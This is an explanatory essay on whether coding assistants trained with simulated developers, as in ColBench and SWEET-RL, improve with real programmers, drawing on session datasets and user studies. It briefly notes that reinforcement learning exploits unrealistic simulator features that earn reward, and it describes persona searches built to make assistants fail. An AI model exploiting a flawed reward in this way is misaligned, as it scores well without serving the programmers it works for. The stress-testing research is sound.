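# Do coding assistants trained with simulated developers work better with real programmers?

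## Training a coding assistant with a simulated developer

A coding assistant is a language model that writes and changes program code at a programmer's request. Usually the programmer describes a task, the assistant asks a question or writes code, and the programmer replies, and they continue until the programmer keeps or discards the code. Some makers of these assistants train them for this conversation as well as for coding. The training requires many conversations, and programmers are slow and expensive, so a second language model, called the simulated developer or simulator, plays the programmer and answers the assistant's questions. A program checks the code at the end, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to code that passed.

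An assistant that has improved in this way might well work better with real programmers too, since asking a sensible question before writing code ought to help almost anybody. But it could also have largely learned to handle the particular language model that simulates the developer, and we can't tell which from a score obtained with that model.

One of the older ideas behind the method is the unit test, a small program that calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A test of an addition function might call it with 2 and 3 and fail unless it returns 5. Unit tests are precise and repeatable. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call them the dominant form of verification in current benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models.

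In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure raises the probability of what it did in the attempts that scored well. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) explains that this works wherever success is verifiable, which is why mathematics and code came first. A terminal test reward is a single score given at the end of the conversation, based on whether the code passes hidden unit tests.

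User simulation predates today's language models. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a paper on simulating the users of coding agents, traces it to research in the 2000s on task-oriented dialogue, in which a program helps someone with a bounded task such as booking a hotel. The common method today is to prompt a general language model with a description of what the user wants and how the user behaves, which produces a role-played simulator. A learned simulator is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned on messages from real users.

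Training takes many conversations. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses many batches, each with 64 tasks and five conversations per task, or 320 conversations in total. A human volunteer in place of the simulated developer would have to bring the same request to the same assistant five times, each time as if it were new.

### A programming task in ColBench

Yifei Zhou and colleagues released the benchmark ColBench and a training algorithm called SWEET-RL in March 2025. ColBench has two parts, web page design and backend programming. The backend part has become a standard example of training with a simulated developer.

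An episode starts with a Python function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) and a short description of the function. The assistant sees only these. The simulator also sees reference code, a finished version of the function that serves as the hidden specification, meaning the complete task description that the assistant lacks. The two exchange messages for at most ten rounds. In each round, the assistant can either ask a clarifying question about what the programmer wants or submit its function, which ends the conversation. Ten hidden unit tests then run on the function, and the reward is 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

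*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the simulator that is instructed to answer only from the hidden information, to say that it does not know when the answer is not there, and to keep to two sentences.

An invented example shows how this plays out. The assistant receives the signature `late_fee(days_late, item_type, is_member)` and a request for a function that works out what a library borrower owes on an overdue item, depending on the kind of item and on membership. The simulator has the request too, and also this:

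```python
def late_fee(days_late, item_type, is_member):
    if days_late <= 2:
        return 0.0
    rate = 1.00 if item_type == "dvd" else 0.25
    fee = days_late * rate
    if is_member:
        fee = fee / 2
    return min(fee, 10.0)
```

The assistant first asks for the daily rates, and the simulator replies that DVDs cost 1.00 a day and everything else costs 0.25. Its next two questions are about membership and a maximum charge, and the simulator answers that members pay half and that nobody pays more than 10.00. The assistant then asks which currency the library uses, and the simulator replies that it doesn't know because the code doesn't mention one. The assistant then submits a function with the correct rates, discount and cap.

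The assistant never asked about a grace period, so its function charges 0.50 for a book two days late, while the reference code charges nothing. If any of the ten tests includes an item that is one or two days late, the reward is 0, the same as if the assistant had asked nothing and guessed the rates.

Zhou and colleagues built each task around a reference artifact for reliability. The simulator can see finished code and answer from it, so it is less likely to make up requirements. Tests can also grade the assistant's function by what it does, without using another language model as a judge. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026) still uses this arrangement in its coding tasks, where the simulator has a full behavioural specification and answers the question the assistant asked, but may not paste the specification or write code.

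### The conversation as a decision process

Zhou and colleagues model the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making a series of decisions with incomplete information. Each task has hidden information *c* (the reference code) and a first observation *o*₁ (the description and signature). At round *t* the assistant receives *o*ₜ (the conversation so far) and produces a message *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ), where π is its policy. The simulator's reply depends on *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *c*, and extends the conversation to *o*ₜ₊₁. The conversation lasts at most *N* = 10 rounds. In the programming task, the reward is zero until the assistant submits its code, and then depends on that code and *c*. Training adjusts π to maximize the expected reward.

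*c* has no time index, meaning that nothing either side says can change it during the episode. The assistant therefore has to find out the parts of *c* that the tests will check and write them down correctly.

A fixed target of this kind allows some neat mathematics. Kong and colleagues consider a user whose intent is one of *M* equally likely possibilities, with a reward only for hitting the right one. For an assistant to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, they prove, the information that passes from the user's replies into the assistant's actions must come to at least

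log *M* − *h*(δ) − δ log(*M* − 1),

where *h*(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. With eight possibilities and no tolerance for error this is log 8, or three yes-or-no answers. So an assistant that stops asking too early must fail some of the time, however well it codes. The proof depends on the intent being there from the start and staying put.

### How SWEET-RL learns from the outcome

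One score at the end is poor guidance for a conversation of many steps. In the library example, the assistant asked three useful questions and one harmless one, and missed a fifth, but its final score of 0 counts equally against everything it did. Kong and colleagues train by comparing the five conversations on the same task. Early in training with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, all five conversations had the same outcome in 31.3 per cent of these groups on ColBench, so the comparison gave no training signal.

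SWEET-RL deals with this by training a second model, the critic, which may look at *c*. The algorithm takes pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a better final result than the other. It trains the critic to assign each assistant message a value *A*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*), so that the values in the better conversation add up to more than those in the worse one. In symbols, the critic learns by minimising

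−log σ( Σₜ *A*(better conversation) − Σₜ *A*(worse conversation) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With the reference code before it, a critic can learn to rate a question about grace periods highly, even in a conversation that later went wrong for some other reason.

The assistant never sees *c*. At a given point in a conversation, it proposes several messages, the critic ranks them, and training makes the high-ranking messages more probable relative to the low-ranking ones. After training, the assistant works from the conversation alone, without the critic.

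On ColBench, SWEET-RL beat the other multi-turn training algorithms tested by six percentage points in success and win rates. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, matched or outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o after training with SWEET-RL. These results date from early 2025, and many newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

Later work got similar gains without a critic that reads the answer. Kong and colleagues' method, InfoPO, gives a message credit according to how much the reply to it changed what the assistant did next. They measure this by comparing the probability of the assistant's actual next step with its probability when a blank placeholder replaces the reply. They combine this credit with the test result. After training with InfoPO, Qwen2.5-7B completely solved 42.6 per cent of ColBench tasks, up from 14.0 per cent. This was slightly above the 40.3 per cent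 of GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model without this training.

None of these figures comes from tests with real programmers. Zhou and colleagues report no trial with human participants, and they used simulated users for both training and evaluation. Kong and colleagues say they ran their experiments only in simulated benchmark environments.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the simulator is for. Nan Jiang's essay *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) distinguishes a "digital twin", a replica accurate enough that a policy learned in it can be deployed, from a "vibe simulator", a rough stand-in for testing a training pipeline before trying it on the real system. As a testbed for comparing algorithms, ColBench seems to be a vibe simulator, and that use doesn't require proof that the trained models help people. But anyone who gives programmers an assistant trained on ColBench is relying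 on it as a digital twin.

Jiang requires even a rough simulator to reproduce the constraints of the real system. SWEET-RL departs from those constraints because its critic needs finished reference code for every task, which a programmer starting a session usually doesn't have. The code the programmer finally keeps could perhaps serve as the reference afterwards, but only for sessions that produced something worth keeping.

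### What the simulation replaces

ColBench replaces the programmer with a language model, the programmer's goal with a fixed specification, and the programmer's judgment of the result with tests.

The language model playing the developer reads every question and replies at once, however many the assistant asks. Lin and Tomlin argue that models trained to be helpful assistants are over-helpful when they simulate users, volunteering information and remembering everything in the conversation. They say this matters more in training than in an ordinary demonstration because reinforcement learning will exploit any unrealistic feature of the simulator that earns reward. If the simulator always answers patiently, training gives the assistant no incentive to learn when a question is not worth a person's time. Researchers have since measured how much the ColBench simulator's behaviour differs from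 that of real developers.

Lin and Tomlin themselves suggest that a partial model of a user might be enough if it reproduces the behaviour that matters for a given task. ColBench does reproduce one important behaviour of real users, who leave things out of their first request. Learning to look for the missing details may be useful in general, even if the simulator is unlike a person in most other ways.

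The fixed specification stands in for a programmer's goals, which are often less definite. In the library example, the reference code settles what happens on day two, what a DVD costs, and whether the discount comes before or after the cap. A programmer making the same request may have thought only about the rates. A question about a maximum fee would then prompt the programmer to decide, and the answer might change once they see the function run. Programmers who are still exploring a problem often have goals that change in this way, and the formal model would need a *c* that changes during the episode to represent them.

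The tests measure only how the code behaves on ten inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that people also establish trust in code by inspecting it, tracing its execution and talking it over, and that a pass rate doesn't show how well the two sides understood each other. Any of these things can affect acceptance, which is a programmer's decision to keep, commit or merge the code. The reward also leaves out user burden, the reading, writing and correcting that a programmer must do to get the result. Code that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 whether it took two questions or nine, and whether the function is eight lines long or eighty.

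In ColBench, the replacements for what a programmer describes, needs and accepts all agree, because the same reference code determines the simulator's answers and the standard for the tests. An assistant that listens carefully and codes correctly will therefore pass, which makes the reward clean. With a real programmer, these three things can differ, and an assistant gets no practice at handling that if its simulated developer never behaves that way.

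### Transfer

Transfer is the degree to which an improvement obtained with simulated developers also appears with real programmers. To define it exactly, let *J*(*a*, *u*) be the average outcome when assistant *a* works with user *u* over some set of tasks. The user can be a simulator or a whole population of people. Training turns an initial assistant into a trained one, and there are two gains to compare:

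gain with the simulator = *J*(trained, simulator) − *J*(initial, simulator)

gain with people = *J*(trained, people) − *J*(initial, people)

If the gain with the simulator is positive, the share that transferred is the gain with people divided by the gain with the simulator. Suppose training raises the success rate with the simulator from 30 to 50 per cent. The table compares this result with three invented results with people.

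| Who works with the assistant | Initial | Trained | Gain in points | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated developer | 30 | 50 | 20 | |
| People, case A | 45 | 55 | 10 | one half |
| People, case B | 60 | 60 | 0 | none |
| People, case C | 45 | 40 | −5 | negative |

In Case B, training did not improve the assistant's results with people. The trained assistant scored 60 per cent with people and 50 per cent with the simulator, but the initial assistant did just as well with people. Reporting only the trained assistant's two scores would make this case look like a success. A report needs all four scores, and the initial assistant's score with people is perhaps the easiest to leave out.

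The ratio also only makes sense if both gains are measured by the same outcome. If the gain with the simulator is measured by passing tests and the gain with people by acceptance, the ratio means little, and it is better to report the gain with people in its own units. That gain also matters more to someone choosing an assistant, because a small share of a very large gain with the simulator may be worth more than all of a tiny one.

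Kong and colleagues trained a coding assistant with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated developer, then tested it with GPT-4.1, a simulator not used in training. On ColBench, the assistant's score, averaged over tests passed and tasks completed, was 0.480 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.502 with GPT-4.1. This is reassuring about the trained assistant's performance with a new simulator, but the comparison leaves out the initial model. With GPT-4o-mini, the initial model scored 0.191, so training raised the score by 0.289. How much of that gain remained with GPT-4.1 is unknown, because a better-informed simulator might have raised the initial model's score too.

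Changing the simulator's manner can affect results far more than changing the model. Xie and colleagues kept ColBench's tasks and searched for personas (general instructions about how the user behaves) that would make a given assistant fail while the task stayed valid and solvable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 44.6 per cent of the tests on average with the standard simulator and 27.2 per cent with the persona that the search found. All seven models in the study did worse, by between 3.8 and 27.8 percentage points. The drops show that *J* depends heavily on *u*, even when the task and the assistant stay the same. They do not estimate what would happen with typical programmers, because each persona was a deliberate worst case for one assistant.

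For that reason, *J*(*a*, people) also needs to be interpreted with some care. It is an average over the programmers who took part, and programmers differ at least as much as the personas do. Training could help those who answer questions fully and hinder those who reply in only a few words, so the average gain would depend on how many of each took part.

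## How real programmers state a task

ColBench's simulated developer always starts by asking for one new Python function. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave the function's conditions and edge cases out of that request. Whether this prepares an assistant to work with people depends on what real programmers ask for and what they leave out, which can now be checked in large public collections of real sessions.

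### The sessions in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool records conversations with a coding agent, an assistant that can run commands and edit files by itself. It stores the transcript on a separate branch of the repository and links it to the commit (the saved change to the code) the session produced. The researchers' program keeps searching GitHub for more of these repositories. By September 2026 it had found almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users in 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 prompts. About 69 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

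These are open-source developers who adopted a new tool early and agreed to publish their conversations. Entire's own repository supplies about 16 per cent of the sessions, so one team's habits affect every average. The collection has no private company code. It also misses some failures, because a programmer who abandons all the agent's work never commits the log. Someone who works on an old, undocumented system at a bank may well phrase requests differently, but we can't learn how from SWE-chat.

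Because there were so many prompts, the researchers used language models to label them. For each labelling task, two people first agreed on labels for 100 examples, and the team then compared about ten models against those labels. The model they chose for classifying a prompt's purpose matched the human label 76 per cent of the time. That is about as often as the two people agreed when they labelled prompts independently (68 of 90). It is still a lot of error, so differences of a point or two between categories mean very little. Baumann and colleagues also warn against taking the labels at face value.

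### What programmers ask for

The most common purpose was understanding existing code, at 18.2 per cent of prompts. Version control accounted for 12.6 per cent, and new code and debugging for 12.1 per cent each. Restructuring code, writing tests and connecting systems were less common. Another 31.5 per cent were classified as "other", partly because the model classified each prompt without the surrounding conversation, and the purpose of a prompt like "yes, the second one" is unclear without it. In a quarter of sessions, the programmer wrote every committed line and used the agent only for things like explanation, debugging and version control.

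Requests for new code are also a small minority in a second collection, although its figures are rather different. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, assistants built into a code editor. The developers had saved their chat histories in public repositories, two thirds of which had a single contributor. Requests to build something new made up 5.9 per cent of messages, and requests to adjust existing or half-finished code 24.8 per cent. Questions about the current project made up 8.2 per cent, less than half the share that SWE-chat gives for understanding code. The tools, developers and labelling rules all differ between the two collections, so the exact ranking of request types is not very reliable.

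Tang and colleagues found them in 15.9 per cent of opening messages and 4.0 per cent of later ones. The opening messages are the fairer comparison with ColBench.

A simulator that only asks for new functions gives an assistant practice with perhaps a sixth of the opening requests it will receive. It gives no practice in explaining how a module works, where the right result is a clear paragraph and there is no code to test. Counting prompts does understate how much writing code matters, though. In SWE-chat, the agent worked for an average of 6.3 minutes on prompts that asked for code, against 3.5 minutes on prompts about understanding or testing it. Training on new functions could still be worthwhile, but a higher ColBench score is not evidence that an assistant has improved at other tasks.

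Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by how the user behaved. An expert nitpicker keeps the same goal and precisely corrects how the agent carries it out. A vague requester gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent, and a mind changer revises the goal partway through. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code (36.7 per cent). Mind changers accounted for 4.6 per cent of those sessions and 8.0 per cent of the others.

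ColBench's simulated programmer doesn't fit any of these types. It starts with a vague request, then answers detailed questions about a fixed goal, as an expert nitpicker might. But it can't nitpick the assistant's function, because the conversation ends as soon as the assistant submits it.

The types are fairly rough. The labelling model agreed with human labellers on only 69 of 100 sessions, and it was instructed to prefer "expert nitpicker" to "other" whenever a user made specific technical demands, even if corrections were rare. This probably inflates the "expert nitpicker" group, which is the largest. The labels also describe sessions better than they describe users, since a user's most frequent type fits only about three quarters of that user's sessions.

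### What an opening request contains

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, looked at what programmers put in their first message. They started with 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat and kept the 1,589 opening prompts labelled as new code or debugging. More than half of these were not the user's own writing. Claude Code had produced 523 of them in plan mode, in which the agent drafts a plan for the user to approve before it writes any code. Other tools had inserted or wrapped many of the rest. Kim and colleagues removed all the prompts that users hadn't written, which left 718 requests.

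That was the right choice for studying how people write. But it also means that about a third of the 1,589 openings were plans written by an agent, which are presumably much more detailed than anything the user would have typed. An assistant in everyday use will receive both agent-written plans and openings typed by users.

The researchers sorted the content of each request into categories based on GitHub's issue templates. Every request should have a problem statement, which says what is broken or what the user wants added. A bug report may also give the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, and environment details such as software versions. A feature request may give a motivation. Anything else counts as additional information. The researchers then sorted the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from GitHub issues, in the same way.

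| Information in the request | Real requests (%) | Benchmark tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: desired behaviour | 5.4 | 73.5 |
| Bug fix: steps to reproduce | 8.9 | 66.9 |
| Bug fix: environment | 3.3 | 25.9 |
| Bug fix: additional information | 26.9 | 47.8 |
| New feature: motivation | 8.9 | 96.1 |
| New feature: additional information | 29.6 | 53.4 |

Of the real requests, 64.2 per cent contained only a problem statement, compared with 2.5 per cent of the benchmark tasks. Some of the missing details are easy to infer. For example, a programmer who reports that the server crashes on empty input has not stated the desired behaviour, but plainly wants it to stop crashing.

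To measure how much the missing information hurts performance, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in a casual style to match the mix in real requests. They kept the code base and the tests the same. All seven models they tested solved fewer tasks in the realistic version. Success rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, with a range from 4.0 to 8.0. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7).

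They then removed one kind of information at a time for four of the models. The casual style made no consistent difference. Removing additional information, environment details and reproduction steps from bug reports lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0. For new features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though most of that drop came from a single model.

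The models in this experiment had nobody to ask, so the 6.4-point drop shows the effect of a sparse request when the assistant must guess. Some of that drop may come from the tests. In SWE-bench Pro, part of the task description specifies the behaviour that the hidden tests check, and an assistant that never sees that part can fail with a solution the programmer would have been happy with. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models of the time, which may be better at guessing.

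### Requirements that arrive later

A sparse opening message matters less if the programmer fills in the rest along the way. Tang and colleagues call this progressive specification. Opening messages in their collection are about twice as long as later ones (1,003 characters against 499 on average) and more often supply background or limit what the assistant may do. After that, programmers mostly react. Messages telling the assistant that it has misunderstood them, some as short as "Nope, still gray," make up 0.7 per cent of opening messages and 8.4 per cent of later ones.

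In such a message, the programmer may state a requirement they had in mind all along, or one they thought of only when they saw the result. Neither can happen in the programming part of ColBench, because the assistant has to collect every requirement before it shows any code. Yet showing a rough version is often an easy way to find out what somebody wants. ColBench's web design part is closer to real work in this respect, because the assistant can submit a draft page and the simulator then describes how it differs from the reference page.

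Not all programmers specify a task progressively. The median session in Tang and colleagues' data has three messages, and 6,715 of the 11,579 sessions have three or fewer. These short sessions contain proportionally more requests for something new, so quite a few programmers seem to ask for a piece of code, get it and leave. But a short session can also be part of a longer job. Developers who opened a new chat in the same repository tended to continue the same kind of work, and the researchers think many opened the new chat to clear the accumulated conversation.

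### What a request depends on

Real requests can be so short because programmers expect the assistant to find the remaining details, most of which are in the repository. Programmers see no need to type out field names, the libraries in use or how the project handles errors, because the assistant can find them there. Agents in SWE-chat typically read and search files before editing them.

Developers in Tang and colleagues' data also used material from earlier sessions to state a task. They had assistants write planning and progress files, then began later work with instructions such as "read architecture.md for context then fully implement". They described bugs partly by pasting error output. About 9 per cent of messages contained pasted logs, and half of those messages were longer than 718 characters, while a third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer. Average message length is therefore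 a poor measure of how much of a request the programmer wrote.

Conventions are harder for an assistant to find. Some teams write them down in a rules file, and one developer in the data complains that the assistant is ignoring such a file. Other conventions are visible only in the existing code or known only to the programmer.

Programmers also attach screenshots. SWE-chat does not collect them, and the chat histories that Tang and colleagues used don't reliably preserve them, so some requests that look short on detail in the data were probably clearer at the time.

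A ColBench assistant has none of this: no files, no history and no error messages.

### A simulated and a real request side by side

One ColBench task that Zhou and colleagues print in full asks for a function with the signature `recognize_tribe(ancestral_data, demographic_stats)` that "determines whether the government should grant recognition to a tribe". The hidden code approves any tribe that already has recognition. Otherwise it checks for a demographic record with an ancestry figure of at least 0.25 and three particular documents.

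For comparison, a developer in Tang and colleagues' data typed this message to an assistant: "I added a course_name field on the backend; update the frontend accordingly". It may not have been the first message of its session, but the developer is giving the assistant a new task, as in an opening request. The gaps listed for it below are inferred from its wording.

| What the assistant needs | Simulated request | Real request |
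|---|---|---|
| What to produce | Stated: one function, with its name and inputs | Left out: which pages and files to change |
| Format of the data | Left out; only the hidden code has it | Left out; the backend code has it |
| Rules to follow | Left out: the 0.25 threshold, the three documents, automatic approval | Left out: where the field appears, who may edit it, what to show if it is empty |
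| Conventions | None to follow | Left out; the existing frontend shows them |
| How to fill the gaps | Ask the simulator | Read the repository, then ask or guess |

In the tribe task, all three assistants whose attempts Zhou and colleagues print got the format of the data wrong. GPT-4o and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B both wrote code that treats the list of demographic records as a single record. The Llama trained with SWEET-RL looked up a field called `recognized`, but the hidden code uses `recognised_tribe`. In a real project, each assistant could have opened a file and seen the correct structure and field names.

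### Whether people leave out the same details

The defence of the simulator is that omitting details on purpose makes assistants ask questions, which they need to practise. There is good evidence that they need the practice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer's pushback showed that something had gone wrong. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27 per cent of them, and in 44.1 per cent of those misreadings, or about one episode in eight overall, the request had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. A single question would have prevented this, but Claude Code stops to ask one in only about 3 per cent of turns in SWE-chat.

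ColBench's opening requests are also more realistic than those of the better-known benchmarks, at least in broad outline. In the tribe request, the user says what they want but not why. The same is true of about nine in ten real feature requests, but of almost none in SWE-bench.

The comparison is more mixed for particular details. ColBench hides conditions and edge cases, which amounts to hiding the desired behaviour. This omission seems well chosen, because only about one real bug report in twenty states the desired behaviour, and no other detail in a bug report helps the models as much when it is included. ColBench also hides field names and data formats, which a real programmer leaves out because the assistant can look them up. The simulator can't give a motivation if the assistant asks for one, since the reference code contains no reasons. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues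 counted how often ColBench hides each kind of detail, so this comparison rests on the task description and a few examples.

In ColBench, an assistant can learn a missing fact only by asking, so training gives it no reason to distinguish questions that only the programmer can answer from questions that a file would answer. Asking a real programmer the second kind wastes time. Training with a simulator could teach the difference if the assistant had a repository containing some of the missing facts, and newer benchmarks such as SWE-Interact draw on recorded sessions from real projects.

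ColBench may also make asking questions look more useful than it is. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, models given sparse requests kept about 86 per cent of their original success rate without asking anything. They could read the repository, and they seem to have found most of the missing information there.

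## How programmers respond to clarifying questions

An assistant will sometimes need to ask about details that aren't in the repository. ColBench's simulator answers promptly from the reference code, but a real programmer may be less helpful. Suppose an assistant asks whether the late-fee function should allow a grace period. The programmer might say "two days", which fully answers the question. They might also say "yes" without giving a number, say "you decide", or ignore the question and ask for something else. Or they may not know and have to check with the library staff.

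After a bare "yes", the assistant has to ask again, and after "you decide", it should choose a sensible default and mention what it chose. Training with a simulator that always answers in full gives it no practice at either. A programmer who says "you decide" would also presumably accept a grace period of one day or three, but hidden tests based on the reference code accept only a two-day period.

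Nobody seems to have published counts of how often programmers give each kind of reply. The SWE-chat transcripts contain thousands of questions from agents, so a count should be possible. For now, the best evidence comes from small experiments.

### Experiments with real programmers

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) studied TiCoder, a tool that asks its questions in the form of tests. The 15 participants were Microsoft staff and PhD students. Each did three tasks, with a different assistant each time. In every task, the participant read a description of a short Python function and tried to pick the one correct version out of five that a language model had suggested.

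One assistant showed the five suggestions. Another first showed two tests, asked whether each should pass, and removed any suggestion that conflicted with the participant's answers. The third hid the expected result of each test and asked the participant to supply it.

| What the assistant asked | Average correctness (0–1) | Seconds per task | Cognitive load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 328 | 45 |
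| "Should this test pass?" | 0.84 | 284 | 28 |
| "What should this return?" | 0.64 | 254 | 30 |

Both kinds of question significantly reduced participants' reported mental effort. Only the pass-or-fail questions significantly improved correctness, and the differences in time could be due to chance. Answering probably added so little time overall because each answer left fewer suggestions to check. Questions from an assistant that writes a single version of the code don't save time this way.

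Participants also gave wrong answers. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, and one test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed result, 0, agreed with it. When participants had to supply the result themselves, half wrote 3. A wrong answer made TiCoder discard every correct suggestion, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a question. These participants had a written description of the function, and someone still working out what they want would probably make more mistakes.

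The same researchers also ran TiCoder on benchmarks, using reference code instead of people to answer the questions. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 69.8 to 80.7 per cent after one pass-or-fail question, but only to 83.1 per cent after five. They call such results an upper bound because a programmer, unlike reference code, can misread a test.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to ordinary programming. Six professional software engineers and eight students added features to a small web application for managing conference papers. Each participant spent 25 minutes on one feature with Claude Code and 25 minutes on another with Aporia, a tool that presents yes-or-no design questions such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Participants could answer, add a comment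 or dismiss the question. In pilot sessions, people had found writing out full answers too much work and a long list of questions overwhelming, so Aporia showed five at a time.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in answer to a question. When they later described from memory the rules their code followed, an average of 4.7 per cent of these rules contradicted the code with Aporia, compared with 12.1 per cent with Claude Code. Reported workload didn't differ significantly. But Aporia also keeps an editable list of decisions and writes tests for each one, so the differences can't all be attributed to its questions.

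Nine of the 14 participants said the questions raised points they hadn't considered. They had no hidden specification to consult on these points, and made up their minds when they saw the question. Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one of the four described questions as "too detailed" at one moment and "too obvious" at another.

Participants in the user studies in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) also strongly preferred an assistant that asks clarifying questions over ones that don't. It is unclear how far such findings extend to everyday work. Study participants have set the time aside and have no deadline of their own, so they are probably more patient than a programmer with a release due that afternoon.

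### Experiments with simulated users

Simulations can test many more tasks, but they mainly measure the assistant's side of the exchange. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. They tested six models with the full description, with the short one, and with the short one plus a simulated user. The simulated user was also GPT-4o, given the full description and the names of the files to change. It could answer only from this material, and otherwise said it didn't have the information.

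When the researchers required the models to ask questions, all six solved significantly more tasks than with the short description alone. But the models differed a lot in how well they used the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the score it got with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent.

The models did much worse at deciding whether to ask. In another experiment, each task came with either the full or the short description, and asking was optional. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44 per cent of the short descriptions and asked unnecessary ones for 8 per cent of the full descriptions. A prompt that called questions critical to success cut these figures to 18 and 3 per cent. Qwen 3 Coder, a model with similar coding ability, never asked under any of the prompts.

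These experiments probably overstate how much asking helps. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague GitHub issues contain more code snippets, error messages and steps to reproduce than the ones they shortened. They also acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks that require agents to ask questions. Half are in software engineering and half in database queries, and each has several missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that an agent can't reasonably guess. Agents can call a tool named `ask_human()`, which uses a language model to check the question against a list of these details. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

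With all the details supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1 per cent of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for them, it solved 9.4 per cent. The other three models, from OpenAI and Google, fell from 67–85 per cent to 1–5 per cent. The drop was this large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The results show that these agents often failed to notice a crucial gap, though newer models may do better. They don't show how often ordinary work contains such a gap.

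Many of the missing details became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61 per cent of the missing details when it could explore the database, and 11 per cent when it had only the task description. A simulator that allows questions only before work begins would miss most of these questions.

Some simulators have the opposite fault and reveal information before the assistant asks. In *SWE-WhatIf*, a simulator prompted with the user's goals made at least one request earlier than the real user had in 77.5 per cent of replays. An assistant trained with such a simulator could do well by waiting for information instead of asking for it.

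### Questions for novices and experts

Programmers can only answer questions they understand. In *Talk2Code*, Yang, Xie and colleagues describe how the same kind of question might suit one programmer but not another. In their examples, a novice who just wants to connect to a database gets a question about connection pooling, a way of reusing database connections. An intermediate programmer has already shown that they understand the task, but the assistant keeps asking how to handle invalid input. An expert gives exact specifications and finds the assistant's questions too shallow.

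This seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Volunteers wrote both sides of some conversations in *Talk2Code*, and GPT-4o generated the others. Yang and colleagues test an assistant with a language model playing the user. The experiments with real programmers were too small to compare programmers of different skill levels, and everyone in the Aporia study reported at least moderate ability in Python.

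Asking about behaviour is probably safer for a mixed group of users. Anyone who runs a library can say what a member should pay for a DVD returned three days late, even if they can't program. In the TiCoder study, participants without the tool's tests had trouble wording their own questions about a task until they thought of an example. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Claude asked mostly about behaviour and specific failures, while DeepSeek-V2 often asked for implementation details that a user might not know.

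A simulated developer with the reference code in its prompt can answer questions that would confuse a real programmer just as well as questions the programmer could answer. Training with it therefore gives an assistant no reason to avoid the confusing ones.

### How often agents ask in everyday use

In SWE-chat, Claude Code asks clarifying questions in about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupt it (3.5 to 5.2 per cent). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on 500,000 sessions, reports instead that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it. New users in that study interrupt in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, so the rate of asking is presumably well above 3 per cent. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it.

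The published rate may partly reflect how clarifications were counted. The SWE-chat paper's example of a clarification uses AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets Claude Code pause and offer the user a set of options. The whole collection contains 8,601 uses of this tool for about 229,000 prompts, or nearly 4 per 100, which is close to the published rate. If the rate includes only these uses, it leaves out questions typed at the end of ordinary messages.

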